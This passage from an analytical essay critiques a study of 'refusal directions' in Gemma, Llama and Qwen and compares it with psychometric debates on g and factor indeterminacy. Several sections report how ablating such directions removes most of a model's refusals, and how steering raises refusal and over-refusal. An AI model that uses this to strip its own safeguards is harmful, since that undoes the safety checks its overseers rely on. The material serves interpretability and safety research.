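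Now suppose the third number is a real refusal signal. Incomplete requests are at (1, 0, 1), hate speech is at (0, 1, 1), and harmless requests are at (0, 0, 0). The differences from harmless requests are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their similarity is again 0.5. A similarity of 0.5 can therefore come from a shared refusal signal or from a shared comparison group, and a statistician would extract a common factor in both cases.

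In the second example, the model has one way of refusing, and the directions also differ only in what the model represents about the request. The confound between harm and refusal recurs for each kind of request, since incomplete requests go with one sort of reply and hate speech with another. So distinct directions for 11 kinds of request don't establish distinct mechanisms of refusal.

Joad and colleagues checked whether the directions reflect the subject of the prompts. Each of the 11 kinds of refusal covers many subjects, and politics and law appear in all of them. The team also had a language model rewrite prompts to keep their subject but invite another kind of refusal, then rebuilt the direction and steered Gemma with it. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other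 five rewritings, two slightly reduced the intended kind of refusal, and three raised it from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance. So the subject probably doesn't separate the directions, but the rewriting changes the kind of request along with the kind of refusal.

#### Refusals of harmless requests

An appendix to the paper compares the four groups of requests in Gemma. The main direction runs from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones. The direction from answered harmless requests to refused harmless ones has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. Repeated estimates of this second direction agreed with each other less well (0.77) than those of the main direction (0.92), but correcting for the imperfect agreement raises the similarity only to 0.12. Averaging the repeated estimates before comparing the directions also gives 0.12.

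A cosine similarity of 0.12 means that r is about an eighth as long as h. The "refusal direction" would then be almost entirely about harm, which fits Joad and colleagues' conclusion that it is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. It would also fit the 2024 finding that base models, which have had no safety training, already separate harmful from harmless requests along this direction.

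But under the model with one h and one r, comparing refused with answered *harmful* requests should also give r, and it does not. The resulting direction had a similarity of 0.47 with the main direction and only 0.28 (about 0.34 after correction) with the direction for harmless refusals. Gemma's refusals of harmful requests thus differ from compliance in a different way than its refusals of harmless ones do. This may be partly because sorting requests by Gemma's behavior also sorts them by content. The harmful requests it answers are probably milder than those it refuses, and the harmless ones it refuses probably include some that look dangerous and some that it cannot carry out.

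These figures are hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests are closer to refused harmful requests than to answered harmless ones. At a cosine similarity of 0.10, that finding could hold only if refused harmless requests were more than five times as far from answered harmless ones as refused harmful requests are (own calculation). The two studies used different models and prompts, and the prompts seem to matter a lot. When the main direction came from XSTest, the similarity rose to 0.39, which lowers the required ratio to 1.3.

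### Steering along the eleven directions

Joad and colleagues report that steering along any of the directions has nearly the same effect, even though the directions differ. They tested each direction on 200 prompts, half of them harmful, which they selected so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, steering raised refusals to at least 88 percent of the harmful prompts and 85 percent of the harmless ones. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both rates near 50 percent.

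When nearly every rate is close to 100 percent, the directions have no room to differ. An appendix gives results for Gemma at lower strengths:

| Share of the highest strength | Harmful prompts refused, all 11 directions | Harmless prompts refused, safety and content directions | Harmless prompts refused, other four directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89–97% | 21–29% | 20–24% |
| 30% | 91–99% | 56–82% | 38–40% |
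| 60% | 94–100% | 96–100% | 47–71% |
| 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

At 60 percent of the highest strength, the safety and content directions made Gemma refuse almost everything, while with the other four it still answered between 29 and 53 percent of the harmless prompts. The team agrees that the directions can still be told apart at moderate strengths, but argues that they share one trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. That claim is hard to judge from these numbers, because Gemma refused nearly all the harmful prompts throughout.

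The first row is also odd. Gemma should start at 50 percent on both measures, yet the weakest push along each of the 11 directions appears to have nearly doubled its refusals of harmful prompts and halved its refusals of harmless ones. Such a gentle push is unlikely to improve a model's judgment that much, so the starting point may have differed from the one stated. In Llama, pushes at 40 percent of the highest strength raised refusals of harmful prompts from 44 percent to 46–60 percent, and refusals of harmless ones from 26 percent to 30–34 percent.

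The gradient argument already predicts that all directions with a positive component along the score's gradient will raise the refusal rate. The slower rise for the four other kinds would mean that their directions have a smaller component along that gradient. The "single control knob" that the team describes therefore results partly from counting every reply as either a refusal or an answer.

The wording of the replies is a second measure, and here the directions did differ. The team steered each model on 25 harmful prompts per direction and had a language model classify the reason given in each reply. The table shows the most common classification and its share for five of the directions:

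| Direction from requests that ... | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| treat the model as a person | inability, 100% | harm, 48% | harm, 64% |
| are incomplete | unclear request, 76% | unclear request, 60% | no refusal, 60% |
| have no determinate answer | inability, 92% | harm, 48% | inability, 80% |
| exceed the model's abilities | inability, 100% | unclear request, 40% | inability, 84% |
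| ask for help with crimes | harm, 88% | harm, 92% | harm, 100% |

When a Gemma model was asked how to steal from an old lady, steering with one direction made it answer that it was a text-based AI without a body, and steering with another made it answer that it didn't understand the question. The effect is strong in Gemma and less consistent in the other two models. It shows that more than one dimension affects how a model declines, but not that there are several mechanisms for declining. A vector that makes every request look incomplete would produce complaints about incomplete requests even if a single refusal signal then triggered every refusal.

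### Removing one kind's direction from all the others

Ablation should be a stricter test of a shared mechanism. Joad and colleagues pooled test prompts from all 11 kinds of refusal, kept those that a model refused, and measured how many refusals disappeared when they ablated each kind's direction. They also tested a direction they describe as built from a mixture of all 11 kinds. Single-kind directions mostly transferred poorly, while ablating the mixed direction stopped 87 percent of refusals in Qwen, 70 percent in Llama and 81 percent in Gemma. They take this contrast as evidence of a shared core.

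The detailed results in the appendix don't support that description of the mixed direction. The 87 percent for Qwen belongs to a direction whose prompts all come from one collection. The figures for Llama and Gemma belong to a third procedure, which also filtered the prompts, and they are the best of five random draws. Directions that did sample evenly from all 11 kinds performed much worse:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
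|---|---|---|---|
| Single kind, median of 11 | 7% | 20% | 1% |
| Single kind, best of 11 | 74% | 39% | 14% |
| Reported as the mixture of all kinds | 87% | 70% | 81% |
| Even samples of all kinds, average of five draws (two versions) | 27–35% | 30–38% | 43–46% |

The even mixtures still beat the typical single-kind direction, which gives some support for a shared component. But in Qwen the best single kind, XSTest, beat them easily, though its figure is 92 percent in the appendix and 74 percent in the summary. Results also depended heavily on which prompts were drawn. In Qwen, the directions from five draws by the same procedure stopped between 17 and 64 percent of refusals.

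Poor transfer under ablation doesn't rule out a single mechanism either, because imperfect estimates of a single refusal direction would work well for steering and mostly badly for ablation, as the edges of a cone do.

The paper's account of the safety direction does not match this table well. The main text reports that ablating the direction makes safety refusals collapse, while refusals of the four other kinds persist at rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent. A separate set of tests supports this, as Gemma's refusals fell to between 0 and 15 percent on the safety and content kinds. But in the pooled test, ablating the general safety direction stopped only 1.8 percent of Gemma's refusals, though most of the prompts in it were safety and content prompts. The separate tests probably used a different safety direction.

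A simpler explanation for some of the refusals that persist after the ablation is that the model asked for missing information and the classifier scored its reply as a refusal. A model can't summarize a missing document, whatever happens to its refusal mechanism, so it will probably ask for the text. The classifier agreed with human judges on 96 percent of the XSTest replies on which the judges agreed among themselves. Many of the disputed replies asked for clarification or mentioned a limitation before offering partial help, and the classifier tended to count these as refusals.

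### Shared latents and the lists of 1,000

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions have similar effects. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. A latent fires when the sum includes it. The team scored each latent by how much more often it fired on refused requests than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the average direction of the ten highest-scoring latents raised refusals and over-refusals in Gemma and Llama, much as the differences of means did, while random latents had far weaker effects.

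In their interpretation, all kinds of refusal share a core set of latents, and each kind also has some of its own. Adding any of the 11 directions activates the core, which makes the model refuse, while the latents specific to that kind determine the wording. Removing one kind's direction leaves much of the core in place.

The main evidence for the core is that the different kinds of refusal share many of their highest-scoring latents. At each of three points in Gemma, the team listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each kind. They report that between 878 and 893 latents appear in all 11 lists. That can't be right if the appendix's other counts describe the same lists, because some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 latents, and any latent in all 11 lists must be shared by every pair. Even these smaller overlaps are far above the 61 latents that two random lists would share on average.

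However, a large overlap may have nothing to do with refusal. Only a small part of the dictionary fires on any one token, and each list draws on a few dozen prompts read at a single position. Suppose that for each kind of refusal, only 200 latents fire more often on the refused requests, and that no two kinds share any of them. The other 800 places in each list then go to latents with a score of zero, most of which never fired. If the software breaks ties in a fixed order, such as by index number, almost the same latents fill those places in every list, and any two lists overlap by about 800. The actual overlaps range from 731 to 977.

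The team's general definition of a refusal latent requires a positive score, which would exclude latents that never fire. If the long lists follow that rule too, ties at zero don't explain the overlap. But with 32 prompts in each group, a latent gets a positive score by firing on just one more refused request than harmless request, so many of the 1,000 could still be listed by chance. The shared pool of harmless prompts also matters, because a latent that rarely fires on them has an advantage in nearly every list. Counting how often the listed latents fire, or comparing lists of ten or fifty, would show how much of the overlap is real.

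The seven latents that the team identifies as common to all settings raise a similar doubt. GPT-4 labeled each latent from the prompts that activated it most, and its first labels include "Harmful content requests", "Impossible knowledge requests" and "Anthropomorphization queries". All seven labels describe requests rather than refusals. GPT-4 also gave one of these latents a label about harmful public messages when the prompts came from all the collections, and a label about unsupported media formats when they came from CoCoNot alone. The latent may respond to something those prompts share, or its label may depend mostly on which prompts GPT-4 saw.

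## How a general factor can arise without a common cause

The 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared had an average cosine similarity of about 0.55. They stressed how much the directions differ, but an average so far above zero could also suggest a common cause. Psychologists have argued about a similar inference since 1904. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general ability, known as g, would explain why. But the same correlations can arise in several other ways, some of which could also produce the similarities between refusal directions.

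The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases. The correlation between two tests is the cosine similarity between their lists of scores, after subtracting each list's average.

### The pattern that Spearman took as proof

Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared estimates of schoolchildren's intelligence with their ability to distinguish similar tones, shades and weights. In a village school with 24 children, the two kinds of measure had an average correlation of only 0.38. But both were imprecise. The estimates of intelligence had a correlation of 0.55 with one another, and the sensory tests 0.25. Spearman's correction for attenuation divides 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives about 1. He concluded that what the estimates of intelligence had in common was identical to what the sensory tests had in common.

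His other argument came from a preparatory school, where he had marks in four subjects, a test of pitch discrimination and a ranking of musical ability:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

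All 15 correlations are positive, but Spearman was more impressed by their order. Classics has the highest correlations with everything else, then French, and so on down to music. He called this a hierarchy and wrote that the values always shrink toward the right and bottom of the table. They nearly do, although mathematics correlates more with music than with pitch.

A single general factor would produce such a hierarchy. Suppose each score is a multiple of g plus something specific to that test, and let aᵢ be test i's correlation with g. The correlation between tests i and j is then aᵢ × aⱼ, so any two columns of the table are proportional. Dividing each test's correlation with classics by its correlation with English gives 1.24 for French, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music, but only 1.09 for mathematics.

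Spearman later turned this into a test for any four measures, called the tetrad difference. For classics, English, pitch and music, the test multiplies the classics-pitch correlation by the English-music correlation, then subtracts the product of the classics-music and English-pitch correlations. A single factor predicts a difference of 0, and the result is 0.66 × 0.51 − 0.63 × 0.54 = −0.004.

Spearman cautiously attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature for later work. He was less cautious about contrary evidence. When correlations between Columbia students' marks fitted the hierarchy only partly, he dismissed them because students choose which subjects to work on.

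### Thomson's dice

Spearman had considered one alternative, in which each ability affects only a group of tests. He assumed that these groups don't overlap. The tests would then fall into blocks, with high correlations within each block and low ones between blocks, and there would be no hierarchy.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that overlapping group factors can produce a hierarchy of correlations. He used dice to avoid any argument about psychology. Each test score is the sum of several dice, and two tests correlate if they share dice. If one score sums n dice, another sums m, and they share s, their correlation is s/√(nm).

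Six dice are enough for a small version (own calculation):

| Test | Dice it counts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

Each of the four tests counts three dice and shares exactly one with each other test, so every correlation is 1/√(3 × 3), or ⅓. The tetrad differences are therefore all ⅓ × ⅓ − ⅓ × ⅓ = 0. A general factor that correlates 0.58 with each test would fit these correlations perfectly, even though no die affects more than two tests.

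Thomson's own arrangement had ten tests and 145 dice. Of the dice, 109 counted toward one test each, and the other 36 counted toward between two and five. The expected correlations between the tests differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a similar set of tests with a real general factor. He estimated that telling the two sets apart would require testing more than 1,000 people.

He and his students then threw all 145 dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys. Spearman's test at the time correlated the columns of the table with each other and corrected for sampling error. A general factor should have given a value of 1, and the dice gave 1.04.

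Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed but thought this didn't matter, because this arrangement and many others like it would pass the test. He also warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction, since he thought the mathematics left the question open.

Thomson's later work replaced the planned arrangement with random draws. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), a defence of Spearman, gives the formula. Suppose the mind contains N independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and test i draws on each of them with probability pᵢ. Two tests share Npᵢpⱼ bonds on average, so their expected correlation is Npᵢpⱼ/√(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ. This has the same form as aᵢ × aⱼ, so random draws produce the hierarchy on average.

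For example, suppose four tests draw on 81, 64, 49 and 36 of 100 elements. The expected correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.54 between the first test and the other three, 0.56 and 0.48 between the second test and the last two, and 0.42 between the third and fourth. A general factor that correlates 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with the four tests gives exactly the same values.

Elements that affect every test become rare as the number of tests grows. In this example about nine elements affect all four tests, which might look like a small general factor. If 11 tests each draw on a random half of the elements, only one element in 2,048 affects all 11, even though every correlation is about 0.5.

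The same calculation applies to directions. Suppose a model has many perpendicular features, and each of 11 kinds of refused request activates a random half of them, all with equal strength. The 11 directions then have cosine similarities of about 0.5, even though almost no feature contributes to all of them (own calculation).

Tredoux objects that chance doesn't explain the positive correlations, because Thomson assumed that every element can help on every test, and a pool of such elements is just general ability divided into parts. The objection is fair against the random version, since the correlations would average zero if elements were as likely to lower a score as to raise it. It has less force against the example with six dice, none of which could help on all four tests. That example needs only the weaker assumption that a shared element affects both tests in the same direction. McFarland's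 *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations* tests a similar idea with simulations in which several independent abilities affect performance consistently.

### Abilities that strengthen one another

Some evidence also counts against Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests correlate highly with g, although they should draw on few elements. Repeating digits forward and repeating them backward seem to need many of the same elements, yet scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas the theory predicts broad impairment.

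Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), list these objections and propose another explanation, called mutualism. Abilities start out independent and help each other develop. A better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn make the child's memory more efficient. The team borrowed the mathematics from models of species that benefit one another:

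dxᵢ/dt = vᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + vᵢxᵢ(Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, vᵢ is its speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j boosts the growth of ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends above Kᵢ by an amount that depends on the other abilities.

The team simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew each ability's limit independently. Without mutual help, the final levels were uncorrelated. When every ability helped every other with a strength of 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted the data well. The team got nearly identical results from a simulation without mutual help in which the limits correlated by 0.5, as they would if one resource affected them all.

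With a strength of 0.05, solving the equation gives each ability a final level of 0.95 times its own limit plus 0.19 times the sum of all 16 limits (own calculation). Raising one person's memory limit by 1 therefore raises their memory by 1.14 and each of their other 15 abilities by 0.19. The abilities are correlated because they all depend on the same sum, and the expected correlation is 0.51.

The sum behaves much like g, since it differs between people and affects everything they do, but van der Maas and colleagues point out that it is not a single resource. One person may have a high sum because of memory and another because of language, so a biologist looking for the quantity behind this g would find 16 unrelated quantities.

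The result still held when about 5 percent of the links were harmful. When abilities helped others in their own group of four more than those outside it, the simulation produced four group factors with a general factor above them, which is closer to the structure of real test data.

Correlations can sometimes distinguish mutualism from a factor model. If the helpful links run in a circle, for example, no factor model gives equivalent results. But if every ability helps every other equally, mutualism and a single factor are statistically equivalent, and choosing between them requires other evidence. Under mutualism, early test scores should predict later ones poorly, because the correlations develop over time. A 1949 study found almost no correlation between scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18, although infant tests may measure something different. Copies of a model saved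 at several stages of training could provide comparable evidence about refusal directions.

### What a dominant first component measures

Researchers often look for a general factor with principal component analysis. If every pair in a set of k measures has the same correlation r, the result depends only on k and r.

The correlation table then has 1 on the diagonal and r everywhere else. Multiplying it by the vector (1, 1, ..., 1) adds up each row, and every row sums to 1 + (k − 1)r, so the equal mixture of all the measures is a component with that eigenvalue. The other k − 1 eigenvalues are all 1 − r, and all the eigenvalues sum to k.

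If 11 directions have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.5, the first eigenvalue of their similarity matrix is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, which is 55 percent of the total. Each of the other ten is 0.5, so the first is 12 times as large as any other. The eigenvalues would be the same whether the directions share one cause or each draw on a random half of the model's features.

The first component's share can also be written as r + (1 − r)/k, which approaches r as the number of measures grows, so the share is little more than another way to report the average similarity. When the similarities differ, their average still sets a minimum for the first eigenvalue. The 11 refusal directions have an average similarity of 0.55, so their first component's share must be at least 59 percent (own calculation).

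The fact that every measure contributes to the first component with the same sign is also uninformative, because a theorem by the mathematician Oskar Perron guarantees this for any table whose entries are all positive.

### Thurstone's several factors

The size of the first component also doesn't show whether one factor is enough. More factors are needed when some tests correlate more strongly with each other than their correlations with g would predict. In the 1930s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed methods for extracting several factors from a table of correlations. In 1938 he proposed replacing g with seven "primary mental abilities", including memory and verbal comprehension.

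The refusal directions fail Spearman's test. The average similarity is 0.71 within the group of safety and content kinds and 0.64 within the group of the other four. If a single factor explained these similarities, directions from different groups should have a similarity of about √0.71 × √0.64 = 0.67. The actual average is 0.42 (own calculation). The comparison is rough because it uses averages, but the gap is large.

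Thurstone's abilities correlated with each other, so other psychologists could extract a general factor from them. A general factor could be extracted from the refusals in the same way. Two factors, one for each group of refusals, would need a similarity of 0.42/0.67, or about 0.63, to reproduce the figures. One general factor plus a smaller factor for each group would also reproduce them, so we can't choose between the two descriptions from the similarities alone.

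### A baseline that all the directions share

Refusal directions can also resemble each other because of how researchers compute them. Joad and colleagues used one pool of harmless prompts for ten of their 11 directions, so that any differences between them would come from the refused requests. As the earlier example with three averages showed, a shared pool can produce a similarity of 0.5 by itself, though the value can be higher or lower in other cases.

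Let mᵢ be the average activation for refused requests of kind i, and b the average for harmless prompts. Suppose the kinds of request have nothing in common with each other or with the harmless prompts, so that all these averages are perpendicular, and suppose each has length L. For two kinds of request,

(mᵢ − b) · (mⱼ − b) = mᵢ · mⱼ − mᵢ · b − b · mⱼ + b · b = L².

Each difference has a squared length of 2L², so the cosine similarity is L²/(2L²) = 0.5 (own calculation). This is because the geometry is the same as in an equilateral triangle. The corners are equally far apart, and the two sides leaving any corner meet at 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5.

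The similarity depends on the lengths of the averages. It would be 0.8 if b were twice as long as the others, and 0.2 if it were half as long. We should expect 0.5 if harmless prompts are no more distinctive than any other kind of prompt.

In this scenario, the first component would point almost entirely away from the harmless prompts. Averaging ten such differences mostly cancels what is specific to each kind of request but keeps all of −b, so the average has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with −b (own calculation). A researcher might call this direction the core of refusal, although it would only represent the absence of whatever marks that particular pool of harmless prompts.

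This calculation predicts the similarities we would see if there were no shared refusal signal, but it doesn't refute such a signal. In its simplest form, this null hypothesis predicts the same similarity for every pair. The data contradict that form, because the real values are much higher within the two groups than between them.

The 11th direction allows another check because it comes from XSTest, which has its own harmless prompts. If the baseline explained all the similarity between directions, and the two pools of harmless prompts had nothing in common, this direction should have a similarity of about 0 with the others. But the seven safety and content directions, including this one, have an average similarity of 0.71, and no pair exceeds 0.92, so the XSTest direction must average at least 0.17 with the other six (own calculation). This means that either the refused requests have something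 in common or the two harmless pools do.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by using matched baselines, where each kind of refused request is compared with harmless requests on the same subjects and in the same form. For example, they could compare incomplete requests with completed versions. If the directions resemble each other only because of the shared pool, their similarities should then fall to about 0, whereas a common refusal signal would keep them well above 0.

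### Twenty-four traits and one shared axis

A set of directions for personality traits shows how large such a shared component can be. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained language models to show one trait at a time, such as narcissism, sycophancy or honesty, and measured how their other traits changed. In an earlier version of the experiment, described in an appendix, they trained 24 copies of one base model, each on a different trait, and recorded the copies' activations on 50 neutral prompts. They computed each copy's direction by subtracting the original model's average activation from the copy's average, so all 24 directions have the same baseline.

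All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosine similarities, from 0.09 to 0.84, including pairs of traits that behaved as opposites in the team's tests. An axis shared by all the directions could help explain this pattern, which by Spearman's reasoning might suggest a general factor of personality. The axis made up about 52 percent of each direction's length, and the team interprets it as the effect of fine-tuning itself, whatever the trait. A shared component of that size adds about 0.52², or 0.27, to every cosine similarity (own calculation), so the lowest similarities would probably be negative without it.

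After the team removed the axis, the remaining structure in the activations was less orderly than the behavior. Traits that behaved as opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs. Of the six factors the team had found in the models' behavior, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain. Grouping the directions by similarity gave five clusters that only partly matched the behavioral factors.

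The comparison with random pairs matters because removing the average of 24 directions makes the remainders sum to zero. If the remainders are equally long, the average similarity between them must be −1/23, or about −0.04 (own calculation). A few negative similarities among the remainders are therefore not evidence of opposite traits.

The main experiment supports the idea that fine-tuning has general effects. It included three models trained on data designed to teach no trait in particular. Their changes across the 24 traits had a correlation of 0.46 with the average changes from training on other traits. In one chat model, those average changes mostly moved its behavior back toward that of its base version. But this shift can't explain the axis in the appendix, because the model there was already a base model. The most direct test of the "fine-tuned" label would be to find the direction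 for training on neutral data, which the appendix doesn't report.

The behavioral results also show asymmetries between traits, which a table of correlations leaves out. Training models to be honest and humble lowered their narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations, but training them to be narcissistic lowered their honesty and humility by only 0.08. Across pairs of traits, the effect of training trait A on trait B had a correlation of only 0.18 with the effect of training B on A when the team trained models on example answers, and 0.56 when it used reinforcement learning. If two traits depended mainly on one common factor, and training worked by changing that factor, each should affect the other. The team ran each combination only once, so individual figures are uncertain, but the overall asymmetry suggests that some traits influence others directly.

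### General factors from different sets of tests

The best defence of g is that different test batteries yield nearly the same g. If g depended on which tests a psychologist chose, different batteries should produce different general factors. In 2004, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues extracted g from three batteries taken by the same people, and the three versions correlated almost perfectly.

*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the analysis with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. These batteries contained many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones, unlike those in the original study. The correlations between the general factors were all at least 0.95, except for those involving a test made up of four similar reasoning tasks, which were as low as 0.77.

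This is strong evidence that g is not an accident of one battery, but much weaker evidence for a single cause, because the rival models make the same prediction. Suppose each test in two batteries draws on a random half of the same elements. Every pair of tests then correlates by about 0.5, whether the tests come from the same battery or not. Correcting for attenuation, as Spearman did in the village school, gives a correlation between the two general factors of 0.5/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 1. Mutualism with uniform help also predicts 1, since all its abilities correlate equally (own calculation). The batteries agree because they measure the same pool of elements in the first model and the same network of abilities in the second. Defenders of g can reply, as Tredoux does, that such a pool is g under another name, and the dispute is then partly about what makes a factor real.

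Researchers could run a similar test on refusal by dividing the kinds of refusal into two sets, extracting a general direction from each, and comparing the two directions. If both sets used the same harmless prompts, close agreement would be weak evidence of a single refusal signal, because the shared baseline alone could make all the directions similar. In that case, the similarities within and between the sets would again be 0.5, and the corrected agreement would be 1. If each set used its own, unrelated harmless prompts, the baseline would produce no agreement. A single refusal signal would still produce close agreement, but so would random draws from one pool of features. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers would have to check whether any one feature takes part in every kind of refusal.

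## Factor indeterminacy and the uniqueness of a steering vector

Even if a single common factor explains a set of correlations, the measurements don't fully determine what that factor is. Psychologists call this factor indeterminacy. Steering vectors have a related problem, because different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output.

### More unknowns than measurements

In a one-factor model like Spearman's, a person who takes four tests has four known scores and five unknown values, namely the factor and the part of each score specific to its test. The model also requires the factor and the specific parts to be uncorrelated across people, but this isn't enough to fix their values.

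Two tests and eight people are enough to show the problem (own calculation). Suppose each score is the factor plus a part specific to that test. The factor and the two specific parts can each be 1 or −1, and each of the eight people has a different combination. The table compares this version of the factor with a second one.

| Person | Test 1 | Test 2 | Factor, first version | Factor, second version |
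|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.33 |
| G | −2 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 |
| H | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1.67 |

Subtracting the second version from the test scores gives new specific parts. These are again uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, and every variance is still 1, so both versions satisfy the model. But D is above average and E below average in the first version, and the reverse is true in the second. Across all eight people, the correlation between the two versions is only ⅓.

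The best estimate of the factor from the test scores, which here is a third of their sum, gives D and E the same value, 0, but it isn't a valid factor. Subtracting it from the two tests leaves remainders with a correlation of −0.5, where the model requires 0. The philosopher Kent Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, proves that no weighted sum of the test scores can be a common factor in such a model. Testing more people doesn't solve the problem, which remains even when the correlations are known exactly.

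### Guttman's formula

Every valid version of a factor is the best estimate plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with all the tests. Let R be the factor's multiple correlation with the tests, which is its correlation with the best estimate. If the factor has a variance of 1, the estimate has a variance of R² and the remainder has a variance of 1 − R². Reversing the sign of the remainder gives another valid version, and the correlation between the two is

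R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1.

In 1955, Louis Guttman published this measure of indeterminacy, the lowest possible correlation between two valid versions of a factor. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, pictures the valid versions as lines on the surface of a cone, with the best estimate as its axis. The two least similar versions lie on opposite sides of the cone. When R, the correlation between each version and the best estimate, is 0.71, each version is 45 degrees from the axis, so these two are perpendicular, or uncorrelated.

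Johnson gives an example with four tests whose correlations with the factor are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. R is then 0.86, and two versions of the factor can have a correlation as low as 0.48. At that correlation, one version would predict only 23 percent of the variance in the other. The versions can also have differently shaped distributions. In one, ability might be spread symmetrically around the average, while another includes a small group of exceptionally able people.

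Johnson also warns that many correlations in intelligence research lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and that two versions of a factor could be negatively correlated if R were in this range. This probably overstates the problem for g, because R describes a whole set of tests and is usually higher than the correlations between individual tests. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.3 give an R of 0.90 and a minimum correlation of 0.62 between two versions of the factor (own calculation).

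If k tests all have the same correlation r, then R² = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which test designers use to predict how reliable a longer test would be. Ward, in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, uses it to show how indeterminacy falls as researchers add measurements. For tests that correlate at 0.5, it gives these values (own calculation):

| Number of tests | R² | Lowest correlation between two valid versions |
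|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

### The dispute since 1928

The mathematician Edwin Wilson pointed out the problem in 1928, in a review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man*. Several statisticians debated it over the next few years, and then the field largely forgot it until psychologists rediscovered it in the 1970s and began a new debate. *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s* (Steiger, 1979) found strong parallels between the two debates. According to *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy* (Waller, 2023), few textbooks mention the problem even now.

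In the 1980s David Bartholomew argued that indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty. On this view, each person has one true factor score, and researchers should report the range of values that the tests make plausible. Bartholomew would say of the example above that we don't know whether D or E has more of the factor. Michael Maraun rejected this view in 1996, arguing that anything that satisfies the model's equations is a common factor, because the equations are the only criterion for being one. On his view, the model in the example describes many factors, and D scores higher on some of them and E on others.

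According to one reply, discarding the factor model because of indeterminacy would mean discarding almost all psychological measurement too. The reply proposed defining a factor by a whole domain of behavior, which the tests only sample. This would help because indeterminacy disappears as the number of tests grows without limit. Peeters proves this for models with several factors, provided the new tests keep fitting the same model and don't become ever weaker measures of its factors.

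That condition is hard to justify in practice. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980’s and the 1990’s*, calls the appeal to an infinite domain circular, because it assumes that tests nobody has given yet will fit the factor found in the current ones. Adding real tests usually changes the factor. With many closely related tests, however, the possible versions of the factor differ little, as the last row of the table shows. The problem is therefore much more serious for a factor based on three or four measures than for one based on a hundred.

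### Rotation

Factor indeterminacy is different from rotation, which arises only when there are at least two factors, and it remains after a researcher has chosen a rotation. Suppose a verbal and a mathematical factor explain a set of test scores. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, explain the test scores equally well once the weights are adjusted. Both pairs lie in the same plane, so a person's scores on one pair determine their scores on the other. A person's score on the first version of the single factor above does not determine their score on the second, since people who score 1 on the first score anything from −1 to 1.67 on the second.

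Thurstone chose rotations by a rule called simple structure, under which each factor should affect only some of the tests. Steiger notes that researchers rarely asked why real abilities should follow this rule.

Different sets of directions can likewise describe the same subspace of activations. If refusal depends on a plane, any two independent directions in the plane span it, and ablating the plane has the same effect whichever pair a researcher reports. But names such as "harm" and "wording" apply to particular directions, so justifying them takes more evidence than showing that refusal depends on the plane.

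### Why directions escape the original problem

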